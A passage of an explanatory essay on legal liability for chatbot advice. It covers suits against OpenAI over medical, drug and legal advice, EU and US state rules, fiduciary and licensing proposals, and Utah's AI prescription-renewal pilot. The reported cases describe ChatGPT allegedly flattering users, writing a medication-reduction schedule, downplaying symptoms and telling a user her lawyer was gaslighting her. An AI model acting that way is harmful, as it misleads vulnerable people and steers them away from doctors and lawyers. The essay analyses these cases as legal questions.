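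OpenAI called the death an "incredibly heartbreaking situation", according to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). The company said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, that newer versions are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

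The evidence that Wan followed the advice is unusually strong. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). A test after her death found her lamotrigine at about a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level. Her father remembers her saying she was slicing her tablets with a pill cutter. Most users leave far less evidence. For example, if a man delays seeing a doctor after a chatbot tells him to wait, a blood test can't show that he delayed because of the chatbot.

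Even here, the low drug level shows that Wan took less lamotrigine, but not why. In The Indian Express' *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy*, her father recalls that she had sometimes changed her medication before and felt that lamotrigine made her speech stilted and her thinking slow. OpenAI could argue that she would have cut the dose anyway. Her parents could reply that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times, so a firm warning might well have changed her mind. OpenAI could then point to the chatbot's occasional replies telling her to trust her doctors.

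Her parents also have to show that the lower dose caused her death. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills some people who take their medicine as prescribed. Her neurologist told the Times that advising her to stop a drug that was clearly working would be malpractice, according to IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'*. The neurologist's opinion is good evidence that the advice was bad, but it doesn't show that she would have lived without the advice.

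Together, these two doubts can make it less likely than not that the bad advice caused the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's chance of dying over some period is 1 in 2,000 on the drug and 1 in 200 off it. If she stops and dies, there is a 90% chance that stopping made the difference. Suppose there is also a 40% chance that she would have stopped even if the chatbot had warned her properly. The chance that the bad advice caused her death is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If the 40% were 50%, the answer would be 45%. A jury probably wouldn't multiply the numbers like this, and California's test is whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. But conduct normally fails that test too if the harm would have happened anyway.

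When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son's suicide, the company answered that his "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI might make the same argument about Wan, since the 2025 wording was in force when she asked for the schedule. But that argument would be hard to reconcile with the allegation that OpenAI's own model wrote the schedule.

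Wan's parents have a promising argument about breach. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec has a firm rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which users can't override, while its guidance against regulated medical advice is weaker. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build a stronger safeguard and chose not to. A ban on all advice about medicines could also stop a chatbot from warning someone that it is dangerous to stop a drug suddenly. A narrower rule against writing such schedules without a doctor would avoid most of that problem.

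A claimant who survives can at least testify about what he would have done with different advice. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued in July 2026 after a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that he alleges ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, then dropped that advice, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care. Even if this is true, he still has to show that earlier treatment would have prevented some of the harm.

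### Whether advice is a product

Product liability doesn't usually require proof that a company was careless. The user has to show that the chatbot is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused an injury. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In filings in San Francisco, where a court has coordinated 12 cases against the company, it calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI made a similar argument to a federal court in Florida in October.

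The leading decision so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. In her 2025 order, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Lawyers disagree about what she decided. The National Law Review reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The case settled before trial.

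That distinction is awkward for advice, which consists of ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. A day-by-day dosing schedule seems closer to a chart than most advice does. But a user who sues will probably do better to challenge a design that makes the chatbot too agreeable than to challenge one wrong sentence. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* reports that plaintiffs increasingly draft their complaints this way.

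Product liability law offers little to people who lose only money. Mondaq reports that a federal court dismissed claims about addictive design against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law required a physical injury. A saver who made a bad pension transfer on a chatbot's advice would probably face the same obstacle.

### Advice without a licence

Laws against practising medicine or law without a licence apply whether or not the advice was bad, so they seem to avoid the hardest questions of proof. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is testing one such law in Illinois, although the person who got the advice was its opponent.

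Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any right to sue again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't. According to The National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), Nippon Life alleges that she gave ChatGPT the lawyer's messages and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that it said he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write at least 44 court filings, one of which cited an invented case. A judge refused to reopen the original case.

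Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million and a court order to stop ChatGPT from providing legal services. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, contributing to abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending on 9 October (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI has described its own agents as going to extreme lengths to reach a goal.

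The licence claim has a different weakness. Illinois has one law against unlicensed people practising law and another, from 1917, against corporations doing so. Kalish thinks the 1917 law is the obvious one to use, but Nippon Life didn't rely on it. The judge may therefore decide only whether a law written for individuals applies to a company's software.

Nippon Life must also show that the advice caused its costs. Dela Torre was already unhappy with the settlement when she consulted ChatGPT, though she might have given up if it had agreed with her lawyer. Any damages would go to the insurer, and Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers and her motion, would get nothing from the lawsuit. An order to stop ChatGPT's legal services would also take help away from tenants who have no lawyer.

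Wan's parents and Winters make similar claims about medicine. So do the parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose after ChatGPT allegedly advised him to combine drugs, as Mealey's reports in *Parents Claim ChatGPT’s Advice Led To 19-Year-Old’s Drug Overdose, Death* (2026). Even if families prove that a chatbot needed a licence, those seeking compensation still have to prove that its advice caused a death.

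### Misleading claims about safety

Governments have an easier task under consumer protection law, because they can usually penalise a misleading claim without proving that it harmed a particular person. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the complaints include allegations of harmful medical advice. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, but they have not yet proved their allegations.

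In an earlier federal case, DoNotPay had advertised its software as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the software performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the commission finalised an order under which DoNotPay paid $193,000. It didn't need to find a client who had lost a case. Requiring companies to have evidence for their claims gives them a reason to collect it.

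Individual users have a harder time suing. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, they must show that they lost money or property, so an injury alone isn't enough. A company can also reduce its risk under any of these laws by promising less, without improving its advice. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis will probably help the company in such cases, unless a court decides that the rest of its marketing suggests otherwise.

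### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It removes some obstacles that American users face. Software counts as a product even if it runs on the company's own servers, and a company can't limit its liability in its terms of use.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. If an injured user presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If technical or scientific complexity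 makes proof excessively difficult, a user who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely can have it presumed. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

In a European case like Wan's, disclosure might show how often the AI had produced dangerous dosing schedules in the company's own tests. The presumptions would also help with the medical question of whether stopping the drug caused the death. It is less clear that they would help establish whether she would have stopped anyway. That is hard to prove because nobody can know what a person would otherwise have decided, and that difficulty isn't obviously technical or scientific.

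The directive may also not cover advice at all. A newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble repeats that information is not a product. A user could argue that a chatbot is different because it writes its advice for one person and the fault lies in the software. That seems a good argument, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

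Even if it succeeds, the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses, so it could help the man with chest pain much more than the tenant or the saver.

### State laws on licensed advice

American states have begun to write rules specifically for chatbots. The table shows four of the measures most relevant to advice.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who can enforce it |
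|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Wording or design that implies a licensed health professional is giving the advice | Licensing boards |
| Nevada's AB 406 (2025) | Claims that an AI system can provide mental health care | The state, with fines of up to $15,000 |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy (2025) | Therapy by AI that no licensed professional conducts | The state, with fines of up to $10,000 |
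| New York's S7263, as introduced in 2025 | Substantive advice that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it | Users, who could sue for their losses |

California's law mainly restricts how chatbots present themselves, so a chatbot that never claims to be a doctor can comply and still recommend a dangerous dose. The Illinois law restricts AI therapy itself, whether or not the therapy works. It would probably prevent a company from offering the public an unsupervised chatbot like Therabot, even if a large trial showed that the chatbot helped people who would otherwise get no treatment.

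The New York bill would help injured users most, because a company couldn't escape liability just by telling them they were talking to a chatbot. But a developer can't easily tell which answers a court would consider substantive, so it might make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Users there still have to prove that the system caused the harm.

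### A duty to put the user first

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, argues that AI already knows enough to replace human financial advisers but has no fiduciary duty. In IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, he says such a duty has "no teeth" without personal liability, because a human adviser can suffer for a mistake in a way that AI can't.

He is right about the software, but the duty could fall on the company. Automated investment services that register with the Securities and Exchange Commission already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, even though software chooses the investments. It is unclear whether a general chatbot counts as an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court exempted newsletters that give everyone the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that asks a woman about her age and savings before recommending a fund gives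 much more personal advice.

Loyalty would be the easiest part of the duty to enforce. A regulator wouldn't have to wait 40 years to see how users' pensions turn out, because it could check whether a developer takes money from fund companies. Loyalty matters because, in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot that promoted the worse of two funds persuaded many people to choose it. The duty to give competent advice would be harder to enforce through lawsuits, since few savers would discover that their advice was bad. Developers might also respond to a broad duty by making their chatbots refuse to discuss investments, which would hurt people who can't afford an adviser.

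### Licences, signatures and insurance

A government could instead require AI systems to pass a test to get a licence to give advice, and withdraw the licence if they later prove unsafe. The best argument for this is that it doesn't depend on users noticing that bad advice injured them. But the test would have to measure how well people do when they use the system, because in the Oxford experiment the models did well on medical exam questions and the people using them often still got the answer wrong. Developers also change their models so often that a licence might cover a version that nobody uses any more. A licence for a narrow task, which a company has to renew after major changes, seems more practical than one for medical advice in general.

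Another proposal is that a licensed professional should approve the advice. The user would then have someone to sue under the ordinary rules of malpractice. OpenAI's *Service Terms* take a similar approach to its product for clinicians, requiring them to verify its output and exercise independent professional judgment. Scale makes this difficult for the public. OpenAI says 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. Spending one minute on each person would take 5 million hours, or the full working week of 125,000 doctors. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take 1,250 doctors, which is feasible, but someone or something would have to identify the riskiest cases correctly. A doctor who approves 60 replies an hour may also be taking the blame for advice they haven't really checked.

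Requiring AI developers to carry insurance, as solicitors in England already must, would give insurers a reason to demand safeguards and charge careless developers more. However, insurers set prices using past claims, and there are hardly any for AI advice. An insurer that covers many doctors can predict its costs fairly well because their mistakes are mostly independent, but a fault in one version of a chatbot could injure thousands of people in the same month. Insurance also pays nothing to people who can't prove their claims, so it works better alongside rules that make claims easier to prove.

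### A duty to look for harm

The last proposal would require developers to monitor what happens to users after a model is released, much as the Consumer Duty requires British financial firms to monitor outcomes for their customers. Only the developer has the transcripts, but it seldom sees outcomes, so a regulator would also need outcome totals from hospitals or banks.

A more serious problem is that developers have a reason not to look for harm, because any they find is evidence for the people suing them. A 2005 US law keeps certain hospital safety reports out of court so that hospitals will investigate their mistakes. Giving AI developers the same protection might produce more honest reports, but it would take evidence away from families like Wan's. The EU's directive instead gives such families more access to evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the developer's analysis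 but not the transcripts or test results.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying several of these ideas at once. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic, a health technology company, lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The system checks the patient's identity and prescription history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal.

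The task is much narrower than general medical advice. The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines that a doctor has already prescribed, and Utah excluded controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can act alone in that class. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions, so a patient harmed by the system should at least know whom to claim against.

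The first 250 reviews would catch a system that is often wrong but could miss one that is occasionally wrong. If 1% of a system's renewals were unsafe, doctors would still have about an 8% chance of seeing no unsafe ones in 250 (0.99²⁵⁰). That system would make 1,000 unsafe renewals in every 100,000. Doctors therefore need to keep checking a sample after the system starts working alone, and to check the refusals too.

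Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. That is some evidence of competence, but the company tested its own system, on a task different from the pilot's, and measured agreement with clinicians instead of patients' health. Utah planned to track safety, cost, and whether patients got their medicines on time and kept taking them. Neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have published results on whether patients' health improved.

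A low rate of unsafe renewals won't be enough to show that Utah's prescription-renewal pilot helped patients. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment can also come to harm, and a cautious system might leave many patients in that position. Utah could find out whether the pilot helps by offering the service first to patients chosen at random and comparing their pharmacy records with those of patients not yet offered it.
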